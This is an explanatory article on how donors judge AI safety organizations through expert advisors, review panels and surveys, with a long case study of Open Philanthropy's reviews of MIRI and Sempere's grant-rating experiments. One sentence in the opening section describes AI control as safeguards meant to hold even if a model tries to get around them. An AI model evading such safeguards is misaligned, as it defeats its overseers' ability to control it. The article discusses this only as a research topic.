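# Expert ratings and surveys as evidence about AI safety organizations

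## What donors ask experts to judge, and why

AI safety organizations are groups, most of them nonprofits, that try to lower the chance of catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Philanthropists and a few governments fund them. Donors cannot look up or measure which of these groups lowers the risk most, so many ask people who know the field. These raters are advisors, panel members or survey respondents, and they judge organizations, grants, papers or agendas. An agenda is a line of research with a stated explanation of how it would reduce risk from AI.

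### What the organizations do

Technical research groups work on the AI systems themselves. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, a list by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, opens with value learning (teaching models the objectives people want them to have) and scalable oversight (keeping models aligned on work that people cannot practically check). Redwood Research, a technical lab, is known for AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. Policy organizations study AI regulation and argue for particular rules. Training programs find people who want to work on AI safety and give them mentors and a first project. Field-building covers whatever makes the field bigger or better connected, from shared offices to career advice.

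### Who pays for them

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the largest funder. In its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the program reports commitments to AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs rounds in which invited evaluators recommend how Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, should give his money. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommendations. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 mostly small grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, when its managers decided to close it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, awarded over £27 million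 to some 60 projects through a fund called the Alignment Project.

Two of these funders are changing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* introduces the LTFF's successor, which has a new full-time team and about $1 million to start with. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, explains in *Closing the LTFF* that the new team did not get the old name because he thinks the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, and the new team has yet to earn its own. His point about track records applies to most of the funders here. When UK AISI announced its grants in February 2026, it promised another round that summer, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

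Funding for AI safety is growing faster than the supply of people who can judge where it should go. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct $100 million. Parikh, speaking for himself and not for the other LTFF managers, doubts that hours of evaluation are the largest bottleneck. He puts more weight on the field's ability to notice important considerations that others have underrated. If he is right, a donor gains more from finding raters who notice such considerations than from simply adding raters.

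### Why nobody can measure the effect on risk

Researchers can test whether bed nets save children from malaria by handing out nets in some villages before others and comparing the deaths. Nobody can run such a test for an AI catastrophe, which has not happened and might happen only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. If the catastrophe in question were extinction, that reduction could be worth an enormous amount, but nobody could detect it from what happened afterward. There would probably be no catastrophe with or without the lab, and if there were one, it would not show that the lab had failed.

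There are also many steps between a grant and a reduction in risk. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. For a paper on AI control to reduce risk, an AI developer has to read it, adopt the method and keep using it even when it slows a product down. The method has to work on models more capable than the ones in the paper's experiments. And at least one of those models has to be one that would have done something catastrophic without the safeguard. A donor can read the paper and may learn whether a developer adopted the method, but can only guess about the later steps. A training program adds earlier steps, because its graduates have to do useful work that would not have been done without the program, either by them or by whoever would otherwise have had their jobs.

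It can even be unclear whether safety work does more good than harm, because work that makes AI systems safer may also make them easier to sell, or may lend credibility to a company that later takes larger risks. One commenter under the recruitment post wrote that Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". That may be right, but it is another expert judgment, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

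Donors can learn less from a funder's track record than they might hope. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional "home run" making up for the rest. If so, a funder with ten grants and no successes may still have chosen well, and telling good judgment from bad would take many grants and years of waiting.

Donors can still see outputs such as papers, graduates, bills introduced and money moved. Coefficient Giving describes its dollar totals as a proxy for how many opportunities its staff are excited about, so using them as evidence of impact is circular, because they reflect what its staff already believed. Somebody has to estimate the part of the path to impact that donors can't see, and donors have four main ways to get such estimates.

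### Four ways to ask

A technical advisor is a researcher whom a funder consults repeatedly on the quality and relevance of technical work, as Open Philanthropy did in its reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Alignment Project has a standing board of advisors. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* names seven members, among them the machine learning professors Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, a psychologist, and Redwood's chief executive. Advisors learn what the funder needs to know, can read confidential material and will answer follow-up questions. The main drawback is that advising takes time from their other work. The LTFF relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations, and one reason Parikh gives for closing it is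 that he and the other managers have other work that often feels more valuable. A funder that returns to the same few advisors also gets the same blind spots in each review.

One-off review panels bring together a larger group for a single decision. The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, who had to compare technical labs with policy institutes and training programs. The round's list includes $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $289,000 for the training program MATS and $336,000 for a hub in Singapore. A round takes six to eight months. Because Recommenders' time is limited, SFF's 2026 guidance requires them only to skim each eligible application. A low figure from such a panel can therefore mean either that a rater read the proposal closely and disliked it or that the rater read only the summary.

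UK AISI used a different method to limit how much its expert reviewers had to read. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed full proposals in depth, and 60 won funding. Because about seven in eight applicants were rejected before this detailed review, the quality of the initial screening matters at least as much as how distinguished the panel is.

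Prices for panel work are rarely public, but *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of a new platform that uses SFF's method, gives one. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the funding directed through them. The platform charges a separate 3 percent fee, and large funders get discounts. The first round is expected to pay out $15 million to $25 million, so evaluators would share roughly $300,000 to $500,000 at the full rate. Unlike a flat fee, a percentage gives evaluators a reason to want more money to flow through their recommendations.

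Surveys of researchers put the same written questions to dozens or hundreds of people who work in or near the field. Each answer takes a few minutes and costs the donor very little. Most of the expense is in writing questions that everyone reads the same way and getting busy people to reply. A survey can show how opinion is spread, which a panel of six cannot. But respondents have seldom looked into the organizations they are rating, and few people could have. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual map of the field's agendas, took about two hours per entry, and its compilers say they are specialists in almost none of it. A respondent rating thirty organizations will spend far less time on each, and is probably reporting reputation for most of them.

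User surveys ask the people who use an organization's output how useful it was to them. For Epoch AI, which publishes data on the progress of AI, these would be the analysts, journalists and officials who rely on its figures. For a training program, they would be its graduates. Users know whether the work changed what they did, which no outside reviewer knows. The surveys are cheap to run, but the organization usually holds the list of users, which may leave out people who tried its work and gave up on it. A user can also be right that a database saved her a week without knowing whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

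### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose six people each estimate the value of every used car on a dealer's lot without opening a hood. Their estimates for each car fall within $200 of one another. The cars have fresh paint and clean seats, but several have engines that are about to fail.

Suppose six people give a car similar prices because they all judged it by its paint. Their inter-rater reliability, which is how far different raters give the same thing the same score, is high. But their prices have almost no validity, because they barely track what the buyer cares about, which is whether the car will run. Asking sixty more people to judge the car the same way would make the average price steadier but no more accurate.

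Wide disagreement is easier to spot than a shared mistake. If the six valued one car at anything from $500 to $9,000, a buyer would know not to trust any single figure. The average might still be decent if some guessed too high and others too low for unrelated reasons. Averaging reduces errors of that kind, and there are standard formulas for how many raters it takes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share.

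Experts may agree about an AI safety organization because they are all impressed by its well-written papers, famous staff, or well-liked founder, whether or not it reduces risk. A donor is unlikely to learn soon whether they were right. Anyone can check reliability, meaning whether raters agree, by giving two raters the same file. Checking validity, meaning whether the ratings are right, would require a measurement of risk reduction, and donors turn to experts because they don't have one. The best available substitute is to compare ratings with outcomes that can be observed sooner, such as whether a developer adopted a method or whether a program's graduates still work in the field two years later. High agreement on a panel is welcome, but it doesn't prove that the panel is right.

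### Where ratings go wrong

Much of the trouble comes from asking a vague question. "Is this a good organization?" can refer to the quality of its work to date or to its marginal value, meaning how much good the next dollar would do there. In the comments under the recruitment post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explains that groups that perform well and could productively spend more still end up with funding gaps because the extra spending may fall below the funder's bar, or the funder may have given recently and have no staff time to look again. A rater can therefore give such a group nine out of ten without recommending that anyone donate to it.

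Raters may be poorly suited to the question they are asked. A machine learning professor with no ties to AI safety can tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but may never have considered whether that conclusion matters for catastrophic risk. An insider, who works in the AI safety community and shares much of its view of the danger, has usually thought a lot about that risk but may not examine the experiment critically enough.

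Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field this small. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is among its first grantees. This does not show that he had any say in the grant, since AISI credits the in-depth assessment to its reviewers and moderation board. A donor relying on the result would still want to know who recused themselves.

Raters also copy one another, often without noticing. SFF's Recommenders adjust their numbers through discussion during each round. Discussion can spread evidence that only one of them had or, just as easily, the opinion of whoever sounded most certain. Outsiders can't tell which of these produced the agreement.

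A small panel's recommendations depend heavily on who happens to be on it. In 2025, three of SFF's Recommenders formed a "Freedom Track" for work against concentrations of power. SFF expected them to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million. With a different third member, a fair amount of that money might have gone elsewhere.

Donors can also misread disagreement between experts. In the same round, PIBBSS, a group that brings ideas from other sciences into AI safety research, got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the six Recommenders of the Main Track and nothing from the remaining track. These sums are not raw scores, since they also depend on how far Tallinn chose to defer to each Recommender, but a gap of more than eighty to one still needs explaining. Some of it could be rater noise, which is variation that would change if the same people rated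 again next month. Or it could be worldview disagreement, which is stable and comes from different beliefs about AI, such as when it arrives or how hard alignment is. A donor can reasonably average ratings to reduce noise, but averaging across two worldviews produces a number that neither side believes.

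## A full example: Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mostly argued in public that machines smarter than people could be dangerous. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to mathematical research on how to make such machines safe, and by 2016 it was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant but had trouble judging the research, because MIRI worked outside universities on questions that often didn't fit into any academic field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy ran an elaborate expert review and published its reasoning along with nine of the reviews. MIRI published its own predictions and a reply, so outsiders can follow most of the process.

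### What MIRI was working on

The research under review belonged to an agenda that MIRI called agent foundations. Its goal was a complete mathematical description of good reasoning and decision-making for a machine that has limited time to think and is part of the world it thinks about. MIRI's researchers expected that developers who lacked such a description would make early mistakes in designing a very capable system, and that those mistakes would be very hard to correct later. They did not plan to build an AI out of the mathematics.

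Most of the results dealt with logical uncertainty, which one outside reviewer explained with the digits of pi. Nobody has computed the 10^100th digit, so a sensible person would put the probability that it is a 7 at about 1/10. Standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the rules of arithmetic already settle the digit and the theory assumes a reasoner who sees every consequence of what it knows. MIRI wanted rules for assigning probabilities to such statements before anyone has worked them out. The rules should still meet basic requirements, such as the probabilities of the ten possible digits adding up to 1.

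One paper was about self-reference. An AI that writes an improved version of itself might try to prove that the new version reasons soundly. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on proofs has difficulty proving the soundness of a successor that uses the same methods. The paper demonstrated a partial workaround in working software.

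### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent three finished papers, one unfinished draft and one result it had not yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, so that the review would give some idea of what an additional researcher might contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who would be one of the judges.

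Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, was one of four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of the four read each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, but no paper had more than two of them. The self-reference paper had only one because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. The unwritten result had no external reviewers, but MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer for AI risk, who each wrote a review.

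Beckstead asked the two groups different questions. He asked the external reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the theory of reasoning with limited computing power. He asked the advisors how far each result advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was any good, and then how much it would help with AI risk to do more work of the same kind. A professor with no opinion about AI risk could therefore give a useful answer, and an advisor could call a paper a success on MIRI's terms without wanting anyone to fund more work like it.

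To gauge how difficult the results were, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers who else could have produced them and how long they would have needed. The form's sample answers ranged from a month's work for a graduate student in the reviewer's department to six months' work for one of the few people in the field who could do it. Two reviewers can compare estimates in months of a student's time more easily than scores out of ten.

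Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, mainly its relevance to safer AI, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. After the reviews were finished, he, Beckstead, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss them.

### What the reviewers concluded

The discussion focused on whether the agenda was relevant to reducing risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it. The advisors generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to reducing risk. Some thought solutions would be useful but hard to find. The advisors agreed much more strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data.

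On progress, most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The self-reference paper was the exception. Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. One advisor who read it thought it was probably the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they didn't expect future AI systems to reason by proving theorems. A single overall score would have hidden the difference between these two judgments.

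The individual reviews show more disagreement than the summary does. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two external reviews of a paper about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. This second reviewer also found errors in the proofs, though they were probably fixable. The two also disagreed about the existing literature. The first knew of no other paper that allowed unlimited delays, while the second cited work from 2013 that already did. Both reviews were negative, so a donor who looked only at the ratings would have missed these disagreements.

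For a paper on "inductive coherence", a standard for probabilities that improve with more computing time, neither external reviewer estimated the difficulty. One left the question blank and the other could not judge. The published reviews therefore contain just three external estimates of difficulty, covering two papers.

To sum up the advisors' view, Open Philanthropy compared the whole set to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done. It is easy to read too much into this comparison. It summarizes a conversation rather than averaging written estimates. It covers five results, while MIRI had put out about ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. It also concerns the amount of technical work, which is little evidence of whether MIRI had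 picked the right problems.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. Its staff thought they could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and they gave several reasons for not choosing zero. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values long before most people took it seriously, and it had helped other researchers get started. MIRI's staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and the reviewers might have been wrong. The size of the grant therefore makes the reviewers' opinion of the research look higher than it was.

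### What MIRI predicted, and how it replied

Before the reviews arrived, Beckstead asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict them. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reports the odds he gave that an external reviewer would call each paper good, "meh" or bad.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | How reviewers responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
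| Self-reference | 10% | 65% | 25% | The external reviewer was impressed |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both external reviewers were unimpressed |
| Slow computations | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both were unimpressed, and one found errors |
| Optimal predictors (unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be unimpressed, but he was wrong about which paper would do best. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found the paper on slow computations incorrect. He later agreed that its proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

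MIRI also made the stronger claim that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more back-and-forth with its staff. If so, unfavorable reviews were weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance of real progress, and that reviewers are unimpressed by poor work 95 percent of the time. If they are also unimpressed by good work 80 percent of the time, unfavorable reviews lower the chance of real progress only to 46 percent. If they are unimpressed by good work just 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to 24 percent.

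A donor can't take the organization's word for which case applies, since a weak organization could make the same prediction. The self-reference paper is some evidence against MIRI here, because an outsider read it and was impressed. Dewey added that the reviewers had described the papers accurately and with some care, which he would not have expected if they were dismissing MIRI for its unusual style. But the self-reference paper fitted an established field, machine-checked proof, and had appeared at one of that field's conferences, so its reviewer knew what good work there looks like. It is less clear whether anyone could have recognized good work on MIRI's stranger problems.

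MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and accepted many of the criticisms, but was more confident than the reviewers that the papers on inductive coherence and slow computations had been steps in the right direction. Soares explained that neither paper was very interesting alone. One gave a method for respecting logical relationships between statements, and the other a method for learning from patterns in past results. Surprisingly, the simple versions of the two methods clashed. Working out how to combine them had led to logical induction, the better result that MIRI had not yet written up. But each external review covered a single paper, so the combination that MIRI cared about mostly went unreviewed. One advisor did notice the clash and thought it might be more interesting than the paper.

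Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had objected beforehand to the idea that difficult results are the valuable ones. He expected that the techniques eventually used in safe AI would have very simple cores, and that most reviewers would think they could have come up with the same thing. This is a fair criticism of asking how long a graduate student would need, but it does little to answer the advisors' doubts about relevance, which had nothing to do with difficulty.

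One critic thought misunderstanding was a poor explanation for the negative reviews, and that MIRI was more likely on the wrong track or not doing much good research. The critic pointed out that Dewey had spent over 100 hours trying to understand the value of MIRI's work, and that if MIRI could not convince him, it would struggle to win over the wider AI community. Soares replied that he was partly to blame. Dewey had written down his understanding partway through the review, and Soares found many places where it differed from what Soares had meant to convey. Soares thought he should have asked Dewey to explain MIRI's views back to him much earlier.

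### One very positive review

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI, as it had said it probably would. It also increased the grant sooner than it had expected, to $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget.

The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. The method treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as market prices, and requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, and was considered outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had never found anyone who fitted that description so well and was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

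Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, on balance, after hearing from its technical advisors, but it became more confident in a more limited claim, that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. One strong review can support a claim like that. If every qualified outsider who looks at a line of work is unimpressed, a donor may reasonably conclude that the work has no value. That conclusion is much less safe if a single outstanding researcher looks closely and is excited, even if the average rating barely moves. For a funder that expects a few grants to do most of the good, the chance of an exceptional result matters more than the average rating.

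Open Philanthropy could not learn from the review what a typical expert would think. The paper's technical quality does not settle whether logical induction would make AI systems safer, which was the advisors' main doubt. How much the review shows also depends on how many people the funder had to ask. If each qualified reviewer had a 10 percent chance of loving a mediocre paper, asking ten of them would give a 65 percent chance that at least one loved it. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had approached, or name the reviewer.

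Open Philanthropy also said it would not normally make such a grant on the basis of one review. The review added to a case that already included MIRI's early work on AI risk and its unusual perspective. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. A donor who remembers only that a $3.75 million grant followed one good review will overestimate how much the review influenced the decision.

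### Whether the advisors were the right judges

Another critic objected that all four technical advisors either came from machine learning or favored approaches based on it. With two others, the four had also written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed a research agenda in 2016 for making machine learning systems safer. In effect, the people judging MIRI's work had just published a rival agenda. The critic added that Open Philanthropy seemed to have had no comparably skeptical advisors for its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked.

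An advisor, speaking only for himself, replied that he couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out with MIRI's approach and moved toward machine learning. The critic then listed about eight people who wrote on an online forum for agent foundations research, but three of them had since joined MIRI. In 2016 the people who understood this work best had mostly already decided it was worth doing, and some of them might soon work for MIRI. Open Philanthropy could still have asked one or two of them, as long as it read their reviews with that in mind.

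The objection is stronger against the reviewers' judgments of relevance than against their judgments of progress. A preference for machine learning could easily make someone doubt that theorems about ideal reasoners will matter, but it doesn't explain why a reviewer found gaps in a proof.

Open Philanthropy also noticed that Christiano, the advisor who had been thinking about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. It thought his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, and counted this as a reason to doubt its own assessment. But he may also have been more sympathetic because he had worked with MIRI. Four advisors are too few to separate these explanations, though it is relevant that he knew the approach well and had still chosen to work on something else.

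### Why Dewey disagreed with MIRI

Dewey gave his own reasons in 2017, before the larger grant. He agreed with MIRI that advanced AI would have a huge impact, that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to the systems people would build. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of this sort to find or fix a problem in a real AI system. If the theory were going to help with advanced systems that resembled current ones, he would have expected some of it to be useful already.

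He also thought that very promising work would have won over more AI researchers. He didn't treat this as decisive, because he thought MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though it had won over few professional philosophers. Given both doubts, he estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that a mature version of the agenda would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming that little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent because he thought it would be better to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. One commenter replied that this approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

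Dewey's 10 percent estimate draws partly on the 2016 review. He called the technical advisors' assessment probably the biggest single piece of evidence on whether AI researchers saw promise in the work, so a donor who counts both his estimate and theirs is partly counting the same judgment twice. He didn't take 10 percent as a reason to give nothing, because few other people were working on the agenda and he thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for finding out whether the work had more promise than he saw.

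Soares attributed the disagreement to two other questions. He agreed with the advisors that developers would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he thought aligning such systems without that understanding would be much harder than the advisors expected, and he gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing which kind of AI came first. Further reviews of MIRI's proofs would not have settled either question.

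### What became of the research

Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI for some time, and a committee set the amount in 2019. MIRI began a separate line of research in 2017 and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 Soares said this effort had largely failed. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities and parted ways with its agent foundations researchers. Its leaders now argue for an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI.

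The advisors were most confident that agent foundations would not help if capable AI systems came from deep learning. Today's most capable systems do, which counts in favor of the advisors' judgment on relevance. MIRI's own change of course is weaker evidence for that judgment than it looks, because MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that any alignment research would succeed in time, including the machine learning work the advisors preferred.

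## Deciding what the raters should estimate

Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers separately about the quality of MIRI's papers and whether they would make AI safer, so a reviewer could praise a paper and still doubt that it would help. Many donors instead ask for a single number without saying what it should measure, so raters have to guess, and their guesses differ.

### Five questions that donors merge

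Alder and Birch are two invented organizations. Alder is a famous lab with forty staff and a generous main funder. Birch has three people working on a neglected problem, and solving it would matter a great deal. One point is the good that a typical safety researcher does in a year.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality: how good is the work, out of 10? | 9 | 6 |
| Relevance to risk: what is the current project worth if it succeeds? | 20 points | 100 points |
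| Likelihood of success: how likely is that on current funding? | 70% | 10% |
| Total value: how much good has the organization done so far? | 60 points | 5 points |
| Marginal value: how much would another $1 million add? | 0.4 points | 5 points |

Alder ranks higher than Birch on quality, likelihood of success and total value, but lower on relevance and on what the donor's money would add.

The marginal values depend on how much the money raises the chance of success. If a project is worth V points when it succeeds, and extra money raises its chance of success from p to q, the money adds V × (q − p) points. Suppose another $1 million would raise Alder's chance from 70 to 72 percent, adding 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 points, or Birch's from 10 to 15 percent, adding 100 × 0.05 = 5 points. The formula leaves out side benefits such as training new researchers, but it shows that a strong organization can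 be a poor choice for additional funding. At current funding, Alder's project has the higher expected value, 14 points against 10, so a rater who multiplied relevance by likelihood of success would recommend Alder, even though the extra $1 million would add more at Birch.

The other four questions are also useful. Quality helps a donor decide whether to believe the results, and total value is the right basis for a prize. But a donor choosing where to give needs to know marginal value, and should use the other answers to help estimate it.

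Some large funders already ask several of these questions separately. The criteria in UK AISI's *How to apply*, the guidance for its Alignment Project, cover relevance and likelihood of success fairly well. A "feasible" proposal has clear objectives and a realistic timeline and budget, and an "actionable" one has outputs that other people can apply. None of the criteria covers what would happen to the project without the grant. This omission matters less for a funder paying for one specified project than for a donor adding to an organization's general budget, but it still matters, because a university might have paid for the project anyway.

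Since January 2025, under the *Simplified Peer Review Framework* of the US National Institutes of Health, reviewers have given one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They judge the team's expertise and resources only as sufficient or not. They then give a separate score for overall impact, which can be good even if the project is weak in some respects. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also has reviewers score each criterion and then the whole proposal, and says the final scores are not sums or averages.

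Both agencies are right not to calculate the overall score from the part scores. A flawless project with no bearing on AI risk might score 10 for quality and 0 for relevance, for an average of 5, even though it is worth nothing to the donor. But a separate overall score doesn't show how the reviewer weighed the parts, so it helps to ask for a sentence of explanation.

### What each answer format allows

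Once the donor has picked a question, the form of the answer limits what anyone can do with it later.

| Format | What the donor can compute | What the donor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 | Averages, and how closely raters agree | Whether an 8 is worth twice a 4 |
| Ranking | How many raters put one organization above another | How large the gaps are |
| Pairwise ratios ("A is worth 5 times B") | Relative values, and whether a rater is consistent | Whether either organization is worth funding |
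| 100 units of value to divide | Each organization's share of the total | Whether the total is large or small |
| Probability of risk reduction | Risk reduction per dollar | Whether the rater can estimate such small numbers |

Raters fill in scores quickly, but one rater's 6 may be another's 8 unless the form defines each number. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI alignment project evaluation criteria* does this for relevance to advanced AI. A project gets a 3 if it clearly relates to the core safety concerns, and a 4 if it also explains the connection well enough for a reader to explain it to someone else. It gets a 5 if it also fills a gap in existing work or has a strong account of how it would help. Written levels like these are much better than bare numbers, but this scale mixes relevance with the quality of the write-up, so two equally relevant projects can get a 3 and a 4 if one explains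 its relevance better.

Scores also squeeze very large differences into a small range. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers compared the value of 15 documents, which ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory. The researchers were connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money. On average, they judged their most valuable document to be worth about 40 million times their least valuable. The ratio was around 130,000 for one researcher and about 4 trillion for another. A 10-point scale can represent such differences only if each step multiplies the value instead of adding a fixed amount.

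The six researchers mostly agreed on the order of the documents, so rankings would have made their views look much closer than they were. They disagreed about the ratios, and even one person's ratios could be inconsistent. One researcher rated a document 2 times as valuable as a second, which was 100 times as valuable as a third, which was 2 times as valuable as a fourth. Those answers make the first document 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Another researcher took particular care to be consistent, yet the ratio for one pair was still either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

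Ratios have the advantage of exposing such mistakes, but they need careful averaging. Suppose one rater thinks A is worth 10 times as much as B and another thinks it is worth a tenth as much. The ordinary average of 10 and 0.1 is about 5, which puts A well ahead. If the form had asked for the value of B relative to A, the same opinions would have put B well ahead. The geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, avoids this problem. Here it is the square root of 10 × 0.1, which is 1, so A and B tie. But the geometric mean doesn't work when a rater thinks one of the two organizations does harm, because the ratio is then negative.

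Dividing 100 units of value treats the two raters evenly too, and people find it easier. However, the shares depend on which organizations are on the list, so adding a strong one lowers the others' shares even if they haven't changed. A rater who thinks the whole list is worthless also has to hand out the same 100 units as an enthusiast. And because the units stand for value, the donor has to divide them by cost before allocating money, so an organization with 40 units shouldn't necessarily get 40 percent of the money.

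### Sempere's experiment with nine grants

Nuño Sempere, who worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, ran a second test in 2022 with real AI safety grants. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* describes how six researchers estimated the value of all nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. The grants ranged from $100,000 for AI Impacts to $1,145,000 for safety research at UC Berkeley. The researchers were friends and colleagues of Sempere who knew something about AI safety and whose judgment he trusted. At least four of the six had also taken part in the earlier exercise.

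The earlier participants had been confused about what "value" meant, so this time Sempere defined it. He asked for the value of each grant relative to the others, judged with hindsight and counting only what would not have happened without the grant. He asked about grants rather than projects because some projects could have found money elsewhere. A grant to an excellent project that other funders were eager to support might have achieved very little.

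Each researcher first made estimates in two ways. In an app, they compared pairs of grants and gave a range they were 90 percent sure of, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable". They also filled in a tree, comparing grants within categories such as AI governance and then comparing the categories with a year of Paul Christiano's work. One participant found the tree painful to fill in. Another guessed that a year of Christiano's work cut existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster) by 0.03 percent.

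After seeing their two sets of results side by side, five of the researchers gave a best guess. About a month later came an hour's discussion of the grants, after which everyone made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value. The process took each person two to three hours:

- 10 to 30 minutes reading about the grants and the question
- 20 to 40 minutes on the two initial sets of estimates
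- 5 to 30 minutes on a first best guess
- an hour of discussion
- 5 to 30 minutes on the final estimates

Including Sempere's own work, the total was 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant.

The researchers often contradicted themselves. Five of them used both methods on nine grants, and in 19 of the resulting 45 pairs of ranges, the two ranges did not overlap. This happened with six of the nine grants for one researcher and with just one for another. If a person's 90 percent ranges are right 90 percent of the time, both ranges should contain the true value, and therefore overlap, in at least 80 percent of cases, so at most about nine of the 45 pairs should fail to overlap. The ranges were therefore too narrow, which was also Sempere's impression. Speed may explain some of this, since the researchers spent only a minute or two on each grant with each method.

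Sempere noticed afterward that the question was also ambiguous. If a researcher thinks a grant has an 80 percent chance of being useless and a 20 percent chance of being very valuable, the range could cover both possibilities or only the researcher's uncertainty about the grant's average value. Sempere couldn't remember telling participants which he wanted.

Before the discussion, many researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant. One researcher gave 71 percent to the grant for GovAI's research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times the share of the next grant. Several grants looked nearly worthless to most of the researchers, who disagreed about whether some grants had done harm.

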